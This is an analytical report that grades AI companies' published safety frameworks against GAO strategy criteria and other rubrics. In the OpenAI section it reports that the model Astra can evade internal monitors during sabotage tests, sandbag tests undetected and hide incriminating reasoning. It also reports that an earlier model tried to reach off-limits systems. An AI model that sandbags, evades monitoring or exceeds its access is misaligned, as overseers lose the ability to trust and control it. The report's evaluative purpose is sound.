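In October 2024, Anthropic published a list of four ways it had fallen short of its first policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, replaced the test tasks specified for autonomy without updating the policy, and not designed some tests to establish the required safety margin. Some tests also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts.

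The missing techniques were probably the most serious of the four problems. A late test still produces a result, but testing without those techniques can underestimate a model and lead a company to conclude wrongly that it needs no new safeguards. Anthropic thought a substantial underestimate was unlikely, and it began tracking such gaps systematically.

Anthropic dealt with the other three by changing the policy. Each change had a sensible explanation, but an auditor would distinguish between bringing practice into line with a rule and rewriting the rule. Anthropic concluded from the exercise that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of compliance.

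Anthropic still deserves credit for publishing the list, because few outsiders could have discovered any of these failures. The current policy requires the company to be similarly open about missed Roadmap goals and changes to safeguards.

### OpenAI and Astra

In August 2026, Astra put to the test OpenAI's rule that it must "halt further development" at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards.

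| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out Critical; paused Astra activities that did not yet meet stricter security controls |
| August 18 | Reported that some Astra training and tests were continuing under the new controls, while its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run it had paused |
| September 1 | Announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release |
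| September 3 | Released Astra |

OpenAI slowed work on Astra, at considerable cost, but did not stop it entirely. Axios described the slowdown as required by the framework, but the framework calls for a "halt". The step that looked most like a halt was a two-week pause in training, which OpenAI said followed the Hugging Face break-in. Astra was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were part of a wider tightening of standards and not simply a reaction to the break-in.

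Whether this broke the rule depends partly on two questions that the framework leaves open. The first is whether the rule applies when OpenAI merely cannot rule out Critical. OpenAI treats such models as over a threshold, which suggests that the rule should apply, but the company did not formally place Astra at Critical until September 1. The second is whether "further development" includes small training runs and safety tests. A complete halt would have made it difficult to test the safeguards, so OpenAI had a good reason to read the phrase narrowly.

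Finally, it is unclear what OpenAI must do to "specify" a Critical standard. On August 7, OpenAI was already introducing isolated test environments, restrictions on network access and monitoring for all work in which Astra acted as an agent. Eleven days later, it wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements. If those requirements were the Critical standard, the duty to halt ended when OpenAI wrote them down, possibly within days. But OpenAI has not added a Critical standard to the framework, and the framework does not explain who decides whether a standard is good enough.

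OpenAI seems to have followed the purpose of the rule better than its wording. It restricted risky work, built safeguards before release and published what it was doing. But read strictly, the rule required all development of Astra to stop on August 7 until the new standard was ready, and some continued. The public record doesn't show whether this was a breach. A good rule would have made that clear, since the point of writing it in 2025 was to avoid improvising in a crisis.

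The release also raises a question about OpenAI's requirement that, if a model at High or Critical can undermine its safeguards, the case for those safeguards hold up despite that ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, reports that Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers ask it to carry out sabotage. It can also deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing. Its written reasoning, which the monitors read, is less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information.

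OpenAI responds that Astra is much less inclined to misbehave and that monitoring is only an additional layer. In one test modeled on the Hugging Face break-in, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into off-limits systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. This is good evidence of how Astra behaves in that test but weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use, because the model can hide what it is doing when it has a reason to. OpenAI judged that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm, a judgment the policy leaves to the company.

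Misuse by customers is a separate danger. Astra refused 91.5% of the harmful requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra didn't refuse the rest, OpenAI added classifiers and initially limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

OpenAI clearly kept one promise. The framework requires it to publish information about its tests, its reasons for a major release and the safeguards on any model beyond High, and it did so when it released Astra.

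### Google DeepMind's late model card

The best-known complaint about Google is that it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but did not publish the model card, a short report that includes safety results, until about three weeks later. In TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025), Google's Tulsee Doshi said the company considered the model an experimental release and would publish the card when the model became generally available. She added that Google had already tested it for safety.

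The reply shows how much can depend on whether a model is labelled experimental. The public could already use the model, and an experimental model can help an attacker as much as a finished one. The delay is not clear evidence that Google DeepMind broke its framework, which mainly covers whether the company assesses a model, not when it publishes the results. Under the current version, only low-risk releases can go ahead without a prior assessment, and a release to the general public would be hard to fit into that exception, whatever the company called it.

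### Grades

| Company | Grade | Elements covered | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Addressed | 4 of 4 | Future safeguards depend on a "strong argument" that the company judges for itself |
| OpenAI | Addressed | 4 of 4 | No published safeguards standard for Critical; newer rules are outside the policy |
| Google DeepMind | Partially addressed | 3 of 4 | No known details of supporting plans |

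Anthropic gets credit for supporting plans mainly because of the Roadmap, the only companion document with dates for work on safeguards. OpenAI gets credit for describing its incident response plans and security program. Neither company has published a staffing plan, which GAO gives as an example of a supporting plan, but the 2004 rule does not require any particular type.

Google DeepMind links its framework to Google's AI Principles, other companies' policies, safety cases, and response plans. It also explains the steps of an assessment. A short public description of its incident procedures would probably raise its grade.

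The decision on OpenAI's policy was the closest. An auditor could reasonably give it the middle grade on the grounds that it specifies no safeguards for its highest level and therefore lacks guidance on implementation. It keeps the top grade because "halt further development" is a very clear instruction as written, although it is less clear how to apply it.

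## What other gradings of the same policies found

Researchers have graded the three companies' safety policies several times with criteria written for AI. Their results broadly match those under GAO's criteria, with Anthropic and OpenAI close together and Google DeepMind behind. The most detailed of these gradings is much harsher, though, with a top score of 34%.

### How the researchers grade

The approach dates from 2024, when only four companies had published a safety policy. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed grading each policy from A to F on seven criteria. Credibility and robustness concern whether the policy would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it. Feasibility, compliance and empowerment concern whether the company will follow it, and transparency and external scrutiny concern whether outsiders can check. The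 criteria have 21 indicators between them, such as whether the policy has safety margins and whether experiments support its reasoning. An A means that any further improvement would be marginal, and an F means that almost every part needs work.

The paper that proposed the rubric did not grade any real company. It suggested that others do so through expert surveys, repeated rounds of grading and discussion, or audits with access to confidential information. It also acknowledged that many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively.

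The nonprofit SaferAI has done the most detailed grading. Its early ratings were out of five, and *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* reported that no company had reached the "strong" range above four. In a later study, revised in March 2026, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four dimensions that count equally:

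- **Risk identification:** how the company finds and models dangers.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** how much risk it accepts, and which measurements trigger action.
- **Risk treatment:** its safeguards, and how it checks them.
- **Risk governance:** who decides, advises, audits and reports.

Each criterion gets a score from 0% to 100%, with 10% for a bare mention. One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. The researchers read only each company's main policy, whereas SaferAI's first ratings were also based on research papers and reports on models.

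SaferAI discloses that it helped write the policy of G42, which came third among the twelve companies. A government auditor would have to treat such involvement as a threat to independence.

For the safety policy part of its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on SaferAI's evidence, but had its own panel of seven experts do the grading. Each reviewer graded only the parts that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades. This method is close to the survey that Alaga and colleagues had in mind, although they preferred more than 20 participants.

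A fourth grading, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), looks at promises instead of policies. It splits eight commitments that companies began signing in July 2023, including testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights, into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company got a point only if its own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had kept its promise.

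### The scores

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues, overall | 34% | 33% | 20% | 21% |
| Risk identification | 26% | 32% | 22% | 23% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% | 21% | 27% |
| Risk treatment | 41% | 38% | 27% | 20% |
| Risk governance | 49% | 35% | 11% | 15% |
| Future of Life Institute, safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- |
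| Wang and colleagues | 80% | 83% | 77% (Google) | 67% |

The median score among the twelve companies SaferAI graded is 18%. A policy that combined the best answer to each criterion from across the twelve would score 51%, so most companies could improve a good deal by borrowing from their competitors. This combined policy would score 75% on governance, the highest of the four dimensions, but only 28% on risk analysis and evaluation, which suggests that nobody has yet worked out how to do this part well.

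Two of the gaps behind that low figure also appeared under GAO's criteria. None of the twelve companies states the risk it will accept as a combination of severity and probability, and none scored above 10% for setting measurable targets for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. GAO's call for outcome measures comes from government management and SaferAI's criteria come from industrial safety, so finding the same thing missing under both is fairly strong evidence of a real gap.

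The Future of Life Institute gave xAI a D for its policy. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D- without publishing one, partly because reviewers gave them credit for having safety teams. DeepSeek and Mistral, which also have no policy, each got an F. A strategy auditor would have had nothing to grade for the last four companies.

The White House scores are higher because the questions are easier. On several of them, a company gets the point just for publishing something, and all 16 companies got the point for reporting what their models can do. Companies that make no audio or image models also got full marks on watermarking. Even so, the average was 53%, and Apple scored 13%.

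The order at the top of that list means very little. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 conditions, Anthropic 24 and Google 23, and the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of all their answers. Two people answering at random, with the same share of yeses, would have disagreed on about half.

In the White House scoring, companies did worst on the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give two averages for this area, 17% and 22.9%. Only the first fits their other figures, because with 11 zeros and a top score of two points out of three, the average cannot be above 20.8%. Some companies may have good security that they prefer not to describe.

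### Retreats from earlier promises

The Future of Life Institute's panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers worried most that safeguards tied to competitors' behavior would lead to a race to the bottom.

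The finding is well supported for Anthropic's February rewrite but less so for OpenAI's policy. The reviewers cite OpenAI's clause on competitors, but the same policy still requires a halt at the Critical level.

Stelling and colleagues found similar changes by comparing old and new texts. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of AI substantially accelerating AI research. Version 3.0 referred only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It also dropped the names of the councils that review safety decisions and allowed the company to consider marginal risk. xAI changed several commitments from "would" to "may". SaferAI found no clear justification for these changes but noted that Anthropic had explained its own rewrite at length.

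GAO's method would miss all of this, because its auditors compare a strategy with a checklist, not with its previous edition. A company could weaken a promise every year and keep the same grade, as long as it still mentioned the subject.

### What the criteria ask

| Question | GAO | SaferAI | 2024 rubric | White House scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What resources does the work need? | Nine elements | Mainly whether a risk executive has enough | Two indicators | Whether safety teams have resources or authority |
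| By when will the company do it? | Milestones | How often it tests; milestones for controlling misaligned models | Only whether deadlines are realistic | No |
| Who decides? | Yes | Yes | Who carries out and oversees the policy | No |
| Do measures show results? | Outcome measures | Measurable targets for safeguards | Whether the company tracks its performance | No |
| How much risk is acceptable? | No | Yes | Left to the graders' judgment | No |
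| Would the safeguards be enough? | No | Whether the company offers proof | Yes | No |
| Do outsiders check? | Oversight in general | Audits and outside testing | Expert reviews and audits | Outside testing |

The biggest difference is over money and staff. GAO devotes one of its six grades to resources. SaferAI's most direct question on the subject, whether the company has an executive risk officer "with sufficient resources", makes up about 0.8% of the total score. Anthropic got 75% on it, partly for the same vague phrase about resources that earned it credit under GAO's criteria. The 2024 rubric covers resources better, with separate questions on whether the company has set aside enough time, funding and talent and whether the people doing the work have access to them.

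On milestones, SaferAI wants a company to say when it will need protection against misaligned models and which technical steps will provide it. This is more useful than GAO's general request for dates because it ties the schedule to the danger. But the criterion makes up only 1.5% of the score, and no company got more than 25% on it.

SaferAI's criteria and the rubric are better than GAO's criteria for judging whether the plan would work. Four of SaferAI's criteria, with about 8% of the total weight, require evidence that safeguards would meet their targets or keep risk within the company's limits. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind never scored above 50% on any of the four.

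SaferAI doesn't judge for itself whether the safeguards would be enough. Stelling and colleagues write that they assess whether a policy describes the required processes, not whether those processes are well designed. A company could set a threshold far too high and still score well for having one. The 2024 rubric goes further: under its credibility criterion, graders judge how likely the policy is to keep risks acceptable. Most people want that question answered, but it is the hardest to answer from a published document, because an expert would need to know how well the classifiers work and what attackers can do, and might still have to guess.

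### Why the results differ

Anthropic and OpenAI each get four top grades out of six under GAO's criteria, but about a third of the available marks from SaferAI. Much of this gap comes from the grading scales, because a brief mention earns full credit under GAO's criteria but only 10% from SaferAI.

SaferAI's detailed governance table makes it possible to estimate the effect. The table differs from the study's main results by a few points. The right-hand column below keeps SaferAI's criteria and weights but gives full marks for anything that scored above zero:

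| Company | Governance score | If any mention earned full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 90% |
| OpenAI | 39% | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 58% |

The order stays the same, but all three scores rise sharply and Google DeepMind's nearly reaches OpenAI's. A lenient scale therefore hides much of the difference between a company that explains its arrangements and one that alludes to them. GAO's rule restores some of that difference because the top grade requires every element.

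Some of the close rankings in SaferAI's study depend on how it weights its categories. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point because of its strong governance score, which counts for 25% of the total. If governance counted for less than about 19%, with the rest split equally among the other categories, OpenAI would lead. Meta leads Google DeepMind by one point but would fall behind if the weight of risk treatment rose from 25% to 35%.

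The effect of the graders is harder to isolate, but comparing two rounds of scores helps. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported an earlier SaferAI rating, also on 65 criteria, in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), from the same month, lists governance scores on the same criteria. Anthropic scored 25% there for naming who is responsible for each risk and 50% in the later study, although version 2.2 of its policy was current both times. OpenAI's policy had not changed either, and its governance score was 38% in July and either 35% or 39% in the later study, depending on the table. Differences of three or four points between companies are therefore too small to mean much.

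Changes to the documents can have larger effects. Google DeepMind's score for advice and challenge to management fell from 28% to 14% between the two rounds, and SaferAI marked the company down for removing the names of its councils. OpenAI's score on the same criteria fell by only five points with no new text, so Google DeepMind's rewrite probably contributed to its larger drop. But after weighting, the 14-point drop lowers the company's overall score by less than one point.

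The gradings also read different editions of the main policies:

| Grading | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House scoring, evidence to December 2024 | Version 2.0 | Trial version | First version |
| SaferAI, revised March 2026 | Version 2.2 | Version 2 | Version 3.0 |
| Future of Life Institute, evidence to June 2026 | Version 3 series | Version 2 | Version 3.1 |
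| GAO's criteria, as of December 2026 | Version 3.4 | Version 2 | Version 3.1 |

SaferAI's published score for Anthropic therefore includes credit for a promise to pause that the company has since removed. The criterion on pausing carries 3.25% of the total, and Anthropic got half marks on it. If the new version of the policy got no marks, Anthropic would lose about 1.6 points and fall just below OpenAI, though it might regain some of them with its Frontier Safety Roadmap or its rules on external review. The loss would be small because SaferAI gives pausing little weight, whereas a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute thought the promise's removal had damaged the whole field. That institute's panel had seen the new version and still gave Anthropic the best grade.

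The remaining disagreement is over Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI puts Meta slightly ahead, while the Future of Life Institute puts Google DeepMind ahead. Stelling and colleagues say such differences arise because other assessments also count things like research output and reports on models. This may explain the institute's overall grades, but it doesn't explain well its safety-framework grades, which use SaferAI's own indicators. The difference in those grades must come from the graders, their weights or the newer documents. The institute's panel praised Google DeepMind for matching its security levels to RAND's scale and criticized Meta for leaving thresholds undisclosed, and it was free to give those points more weight than SaferAI does. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the panel agreed on the order.

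## How government strategies score, and whether the standard suits companies

Most government strategies do poorly on GAO's criteria. In its 2004 audit of seven strategies, GAO gave 42 grades, of which 7 were "addressed", 26 "partially addressed" and 9 "not addressed". Under a slightly adapted version of the same rule, the three AI companies got the top grade in 9 of 18 cases and the bottom grade in none. Differences in grading explain part of this gap, and one can reasonably argue that the standard doesn't suit companies at all.

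### Eleven government strategies

| Strategy | Audited | Addressed | Partially addressed | Not addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland security | 2004 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Physical infrastructure | 2004 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Securing cyberspace | 2004 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Combating terrorism | 2004 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Money laundering | 2004 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 2004 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| National security | 2004 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
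| 5G mobile networks | 2020 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| National cybersecurity | 2024 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Quantum threat to encryption | 2024 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Quantum computing | 2026 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Yim testified that none of the 2004 strategies estimated its costs, in total or for any single goal or activity. All seven got the middle grade for goals, because they listed many actions but rarely set priorities, deadlines or measures. The money laundering strategy did set priorities, but it set more than agencies could achieve in a reasonable time and didn't rank them. The National Security Strategy, which came last, often assigned tasks only to "the United States", which doesn't tell officials who is responsible.

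The 5G strategy, which covers protecting the newest mobile networks from hackers and spies, did little better. GAO's *National Security* reports that it didn't address costs. Officials said they had deliberately kept the strategy general and would put the details in an implementation plan, but they couldn't tell GAO whether that plan would cover all six characteristics. GAO recommended that it do so, but the White House had not acted on the recommendation by November 2021. Google DeepMind takes a similar risk by waiting to choose safeguards until a model reaches an alert threshold.

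GAO's *Future of Cybersecurity* is about the risk that a future quantum computer could break the encryption protecting government and commercial data. The government's strategy was spread across documents written over eight years, with no single organization in charge. The documents didn't define when a quantum computer would count as a threat. GAO suggested specifying which encryption methods the computer could defeat and how quickly, for example within a week. AI companies face the same task when they write capability thresholds, and they have put much more work into it than the government has.

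These documents did include a cost estimate for one of their three goals. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) estimated that moving federal agencies' priority systems to safer encryption would cost $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. It warned that the figure was very uncertain, and agencies must update their estimates every year. The national cyber director cited OMB's rules as a reason not to estimate costs for the cybersecurity strategy, but OMB's own estimate makes that objection look weaker. An AI company could publish a rough figure with a similar warning.

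GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026) also reviews the government's strategy for developing quantum computers. Officials told GAO that detailed national objectives were impractical because the technology was too new and its economic value unclear. GAO replied that finding out the economic value could itself be an objective, and that the Energy Department had set milestones, such as 1,000 low-error qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) within five years and 10,000 within ten. AI companies have similar doubts about measuring safeguards, and they could likewise set a goal of developing a measure by a certain date.

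### A program that did better

The Defense Department has a program to certify that its contractors protect sensitive information. In *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), GAO found that the program's plans addressed six of seven elements of strategic planning, including resources and performance measures. The table above omits this result because GAO used those seven elements instead of the six characteristics. But the result shows that a government body can satisfy auditors on resources and performance measures, where every strategy in the table fell short.

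In 2021 GAO recommended that the department running the program develop outcome measures for it, and the department did so. It probably helped that the program is narrower than a national strategy and that only one department runs it. White House officials later told GAO that cybersecurity in general had no such measures. That may be true of the field as a whole, but at least one program was evidently able to develop them.

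The department fell short on planning for events outside its control. The program depends on private organizations to assess contractors, and by December 2025 only 92 were authorized, for an industry of about 200,000 companies. Not all of them will need an outside assessment, but a shortage of assessors is an obvious risk. Officials said they hadn't planned for such problems because they couldn't control them, and that they could issue waivers if necessary. GAO answered that a lack of control is a reason to plan, and that frequent waivers could undermine the program.

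### Audits of AI strategies

Auditors have found similar gaps in governments' strategies for AI, although these strategies are mainly about promoting the technology. In 2024, the European Court of Auditors reported on the AI plans that the European Commission had agreed with member countries in 2018 and 2021. It considered the plans comprehensive and broadly in line with international best practice. But it found the investment targets vague and outdated, and it was unclear how much each country should contribute to the goal of €20 billion a year in public and private money. The Commission also had not set up a proper system for monitoring how the investments performed.

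The European Commission (2024) replied that it had started work on a new monitoring framework in 2023. It also argued that the 2018 plan had evidently succeeded, because it had led to 23 national AI strategies, and reported that the EU had put more than €3 billion into AI research and development in 2021 and 2022. Both are output measures, and a country can adopt a strategy and spend a great deal without getting much useful AI.

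In Britain, the National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) found that the 2021 National AI Strategy lacked a coherent plan for helping public bodies adopt AI. The government began drafting a separate adoption strategy in 2023. According to the office's *Government encouraged to tackle barriers to realising the benefits of AI*, the draft was at an early stage and did not yet establish who was responsible overall, how the government would fund the work or how it would measure performance. The strategies GAO reviewed and the AI companies most often lose marks on the same three subjects, except that Anthropic and OpenAI do well on responsibility.

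### How the companies compare

| Characteristic | Top grades among 11 government strategies | Top grades among 3 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, scope and methodology | 4 | 2 |
| Problem definition and risk assessment | 6 | 3 |
| Goals and performance measures | 0 | 0 |
| Resources and risk management | 0 | 0 |
| Roles and responsibilities | 2 | 2 |
| Integration and implementation | 1 | 2 |

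Companies and governments are weakest on the same two subjects. A company could fairly point out that none of these eleven strategies got the top grade on either one. That makes the companies' middle grades less embarrassing, but the missing information would still be just as useful.

The companies' lead on roles and implementation is less impressive than it looks. A company has one chief executive, whereas a national strategy may need a dozen agencies and several levels of government to cooperate. Anthropic and OpenAI also get credit for their companion documents, but in 2004 GAO graded each strategy alone. Yim acknowledged that two presidential directives from December 2003 had filled some gaps in the strategies by setting priorities and milestones and assigning responsibilities. Google DeepMind, whose document set contains only its main policy, has the same six grades as the 2003 strategy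 for securing cyberspace.

### What the law requires of agencies

GAO's auditors consider the six characteristics desirable. According to Yim, no law or presidential order requires all national strategies to have them, so an agency that leaves out the costs often isn't breaking any rule.

Congress prescribes the contents of some strategies. The National Quantum Initiative Act of 2018 calls for goals, priorities and metrics, with five-year plans due in December 2019 and December 2024. An official told GAO that the overall plan was still unfinished in August 2025.

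Under the Federal Agency Performance Act of 2024, agencies must also review every year whether they are meeting the goals in their strategic plans. GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2026) divides this duty into 15 requirements and compares them with OMB's guidance and the procedures of four agencies.

| Body | Requirements fully addressed | Held a review in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OMB (guidance for all agencies) | 10 of 15 | Not applicable |
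| Treasury | 13 of 15 | No |
| Homeland Security | 12 of 15 | Yes |
| State | No current procedures | No |
| General Services Administration | No detailed procedures | No |

State Department officials said they had been busy restructuring, and the Treasury had worked on new goals instead. The General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, said OMB had told it not to hold a review, but gave GAO no document to prove this. OMB's guidance also let agencies leave some results out of their reports after a change of president, which the law does not allow.

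GAO responded with recommendations, as it does when a strategy lacks something desirable but not required. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025) reports that agencies had implemented 70% of its recommendations after four years, which is respectable for advice but low for legal duties. By contrast, a company that violates the safety framework it has published under California law can be fined.

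### The case against the comparison

Someone defending the companies could argue that GAO wrote its criteria for organizations that spend taxes. Citizens can't take their taxes elsewhere, so Congress demands a full account on their behalf. An AI company spends money from investors and customers, who can leave if they dislike how it is run.

Unlike a federal department, a company that misses a published deadline can also lose business to a competitor. Publishing its security goals, staffing and delays helps its competitors and perhaps thieves. It also lets critics point to missed goals, which they can't do with a company that never announced any. If outsiders keep grading companies on what they publish, companies may reasonably respond by publishing less.

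The pace of policy revisions makes the comparison even harder. GAO worked on its quantum computing audit from August 2024 to March 2026, and Anthropic published four editions of its policy in those 19 months. A detailed plan can be out of date within weeks of a new model's release. A company that expects auditors to treat every revision as a weakening of its commitments may also hesitate to correct a mistake.

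A defender could go further and deny that a safety policy is a strategy. A strategy organizes many people's work toward a goal, while a safety policy is closer to a decision rule, such as not releasing a model with a certain capability unless certain safeguards are in place. Airlines have rules for when a pilot must abandon a landing. These rules contain no budget or milestones, and adding them would not make anyone safer. The pilot needs to recognize the situation and know what to do. On this view, OpenAI's instruction to halt development at Critical is worth more than a dozen of GAO's elements, and an auditor who marks the policy down for having no budget misunderstands its purpose.

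Even a complete plan may not reduce the risk. A company could raise its grades by hiring consultants to fill every gap in its documents, without improving any safeguards. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy, it abandoned its implied promise to pause, yet the rewrite probably raised its grade for implementation.

### Replies to the objections

The argument about money is the easiest to answer. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes the deaths of thousands of people, most of whom would be neither investors nor customers and so couldn't avoid the risk by withholding their money. That is a good reason, whoever is paying, to ask who is in charge and whether the safeguards work.

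Governments already put such questions to private companies. The Pentagon created its certification program after its inspector general found in 2019 that contractors did not consistently protect sensitive information. Contractors that handle sensitive defense information now need an outside assessment every three years. The comparison is imperfect because contractors can choose not to work for the government. But California and other governments now rely on AI companies' published frameworks, and a vague framework gives a regulator little to enforce.

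Secrecy is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because GAO accepts a general description of confidential material and a frank statement of what nobody can measure yet. Candor is more likely to be punished in the press than in a strategy audit, because GAO's method gives credit for setting a deadline and doesn't penalize missing it. Anthropic's dated goals earned it credit for an element that OpenAI and Google DeepMind missed, even though Anthropic later postponed or dropped some of those goals.

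The criteria also allow a company to revise its policy. Yim called strategies "starting points" and expected them to improve with feedback. GAO's quantum audit took 19 months, partly because the auditors also interviewed officials, visited agencies and companies, and examined the training of quantum specialists. Comparing a published policy with 35 elements takes far less time, so outsiders could repeat it for each new version.

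A safety policy is partly a decision rule, which justifies giving clear thresholds and instructions more weight than GAO does. But the landing rule works only because the pilot can always climb away. Other people have already designed the aircraft, trained the pilot and loaded enough fuel for a second attempt, all with plans and budgets. AI companies' rules often call for safeguards that don't exist yet. If a model crosses a threshold and the necessary security will take a year to build, the company has to stop for a year or break the rule, and it will be under enormous pressure not to stop. A rule that depends on future safeguards therefore needs a plan for building them, with dates, staff and money.

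### Whether better plans bring better results

The objection about paperwork is the hardest to answer, because the case for complete strategies rests more on reasoning than on evidence. Yim said that only time would show what the seven strategies were worth. None of the audits described above compares a strategy's grades with what it later achieved. Such a study would be difficult, because there are only eleven strategies and they deal with very different problems.

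The 2002 National Security Strategy shows that a strategy's grades can differ from its importance. It got the worst grades of the seven but was arguably the most influential, since it set out the doctrine of preemptive military action that the Bush administration used to justify invading Iraq. That influence doesn't mean the strategy succeeded, and a section on costs and risks could have been useful in deciding whether to invade.

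The evidence for regular reviews is slightly better. GAO found in earlier work that they helped agencies' leaders focus on the objectives that most needed attention. Homeland Security officials said their 2025 review helped the department decide how to use its resources. But this testimony comes from people who ran the reviews, and it is about how they made decisions, not whether the country became safer.

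A gap in a policy is therefore more informative than a good overall grade. If a company sets no date for a safeguard, outsiders can't tell whether the safeguard is late, even if good plans don't generally lead to good results.

### Which criteria suit a company

| Characteristic | Fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, scope and methodology | Fair | Scope and definitions decide which models the rules cover; who drafted the policy matters less |
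| Problem definition and risk assessment | Good | The company often knows more about its models' dangers than anyone outside |
| Goals and performance measures | Good | Outsiders need to know whether safeguards work and will be ready in time |
| Resources and risk management | Mixed | The needs of expensive safeguards matter; rules meant to protect taxpayers don't |
| Roles and responsibilities | Good | Someone has to be able to stop a release, and others have to know who |
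| Integration and implementation | Mixed | Instructions for staff matter; links to other organizations' policies matter less |

Planning for outside events, an element of the list GAO used for the Pentagon's program, would suit AI companies better than several of the 35. Competitors are the most important outside influence on these policies, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both written down in advance how they might respond to them. The Pentagon had not done as much for its shortage of assessors. But GAO's warning about waivers also applies to OpenAI's clause on competitors, since a company that relaxed its safeguards every time a rival did would soon have little of its policy left. The companies could also run short of qualified outside reviewers, particularly once Illinois starts requiring annual audits in 2028.

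The yearly review that federal law requires of agencies would also work well for companies. The agency's head must lead the review, people inside and outside the agency must take part, and the agency must publish the results with a plan for any goal at risk. OpenAI already promises a yearly review of its main policy, and under this requirement it would have to publish the outcome.
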